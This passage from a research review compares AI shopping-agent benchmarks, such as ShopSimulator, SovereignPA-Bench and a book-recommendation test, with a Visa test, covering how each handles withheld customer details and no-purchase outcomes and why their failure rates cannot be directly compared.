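Several other tests meet part of the definition. In *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an AI shopper starts with a deliberately vague request and gives details only when the model asks. The shopper is also instructed to refuse the purchase if the information is incomplete, which is close to requiring discovery. But the researchers, who work at Alibaba, wrote each task around a single target product, so buying nothing is never right. In *RealWorldShop*, a session succeeds only if it reaches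 a purchase decision, and a customer who leaves without one counts against the model. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a test in which the model talks with the customer for up to five turns and recommends five products. The model succeeds if the customer then picks the product that is best for them, so this test doesn't allow for a refusal either.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tests agents on bookings and purchases. In 12% of its situations, nothing suitable is within the budget, so the agent should book nothing and say so. The test also records how many of the necessary questions the agent asked, but reports this separately from success, so an agent that should have asked whether the customer still wanted a nonstop flight can guess correctly and pass. The agent must still ask before sharing certain personal details or spending above a set amount.

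The book test by Narasimhan and Narasimhan, which came out in the same month as Visa's, also comes close to enforcing discovery, though it has no separate rule for it. In 15 of its 150 requests, no book is suitable and the model should recommend nothing. The researchers chose these requests so that ignoring any one requirement would leave at least three matching books. A model that misses a requirement will therefore usually recommend one of them and fail. In the other 135 requests, though, a model can miss a requirement, recommend a book that happens to meet it, and pass.

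Visa's claim holds against all of these tests, although an obscure earlier benchmark could have combined the same two conditions. The claim is small, because other researchers had already used shoppers who withhold information and tasks where the right answer is to buy nothing. Visa added a single passing rule that requires both. Fortune's summary of the article by Roberts called the test "a first of its kind experiment", which claims more than Visa's own footnote does.

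### Why the failure rates can't be ranked

The best model in *EComAgentBench* failed 42.9% of its tasks, almost the same as the 42.8% that Visa reported for all its models together. Visa's average model may have matched the other test's best because Visa's ranking includes newer models that are better shoppers, not because its test is easier. The Shopee test also requires evidence from customer reviews and a search through millions of products, while a model can fail a task in Visa's test even after choosing the right product.

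A single design choice can change a failure rate by more than most models differ from each other. The book test used the same models and requests in three versions. The failure rate was 2.5% when customers stated everything, 24.4% when they waited for questions, and 71.7% when they refused to reveal at least one requirement and the model had to work it out from the books they rejected.

The other two tests in the table don't produce a comparable rate. Bansal and colleagues measured customers' benefit in dollars, and that total can be high even if a few agents bought the wrong thing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* measured failures by merchants, so its 18.9% is the share of sites with unreadable home pages, not the share of bad purchases by a model.

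Researchers could run the same models through two of these tests and compare the rankings. If the models that lead Visa's ranking also led the Shopee one, both tests would probably be measuring a similar skill, even if their percentages were far apart. Researchers could also score one set of conversations under both tests' rules. The gap between the two pass rates would show how much of the difference in the tests' results comes from scoring alone.
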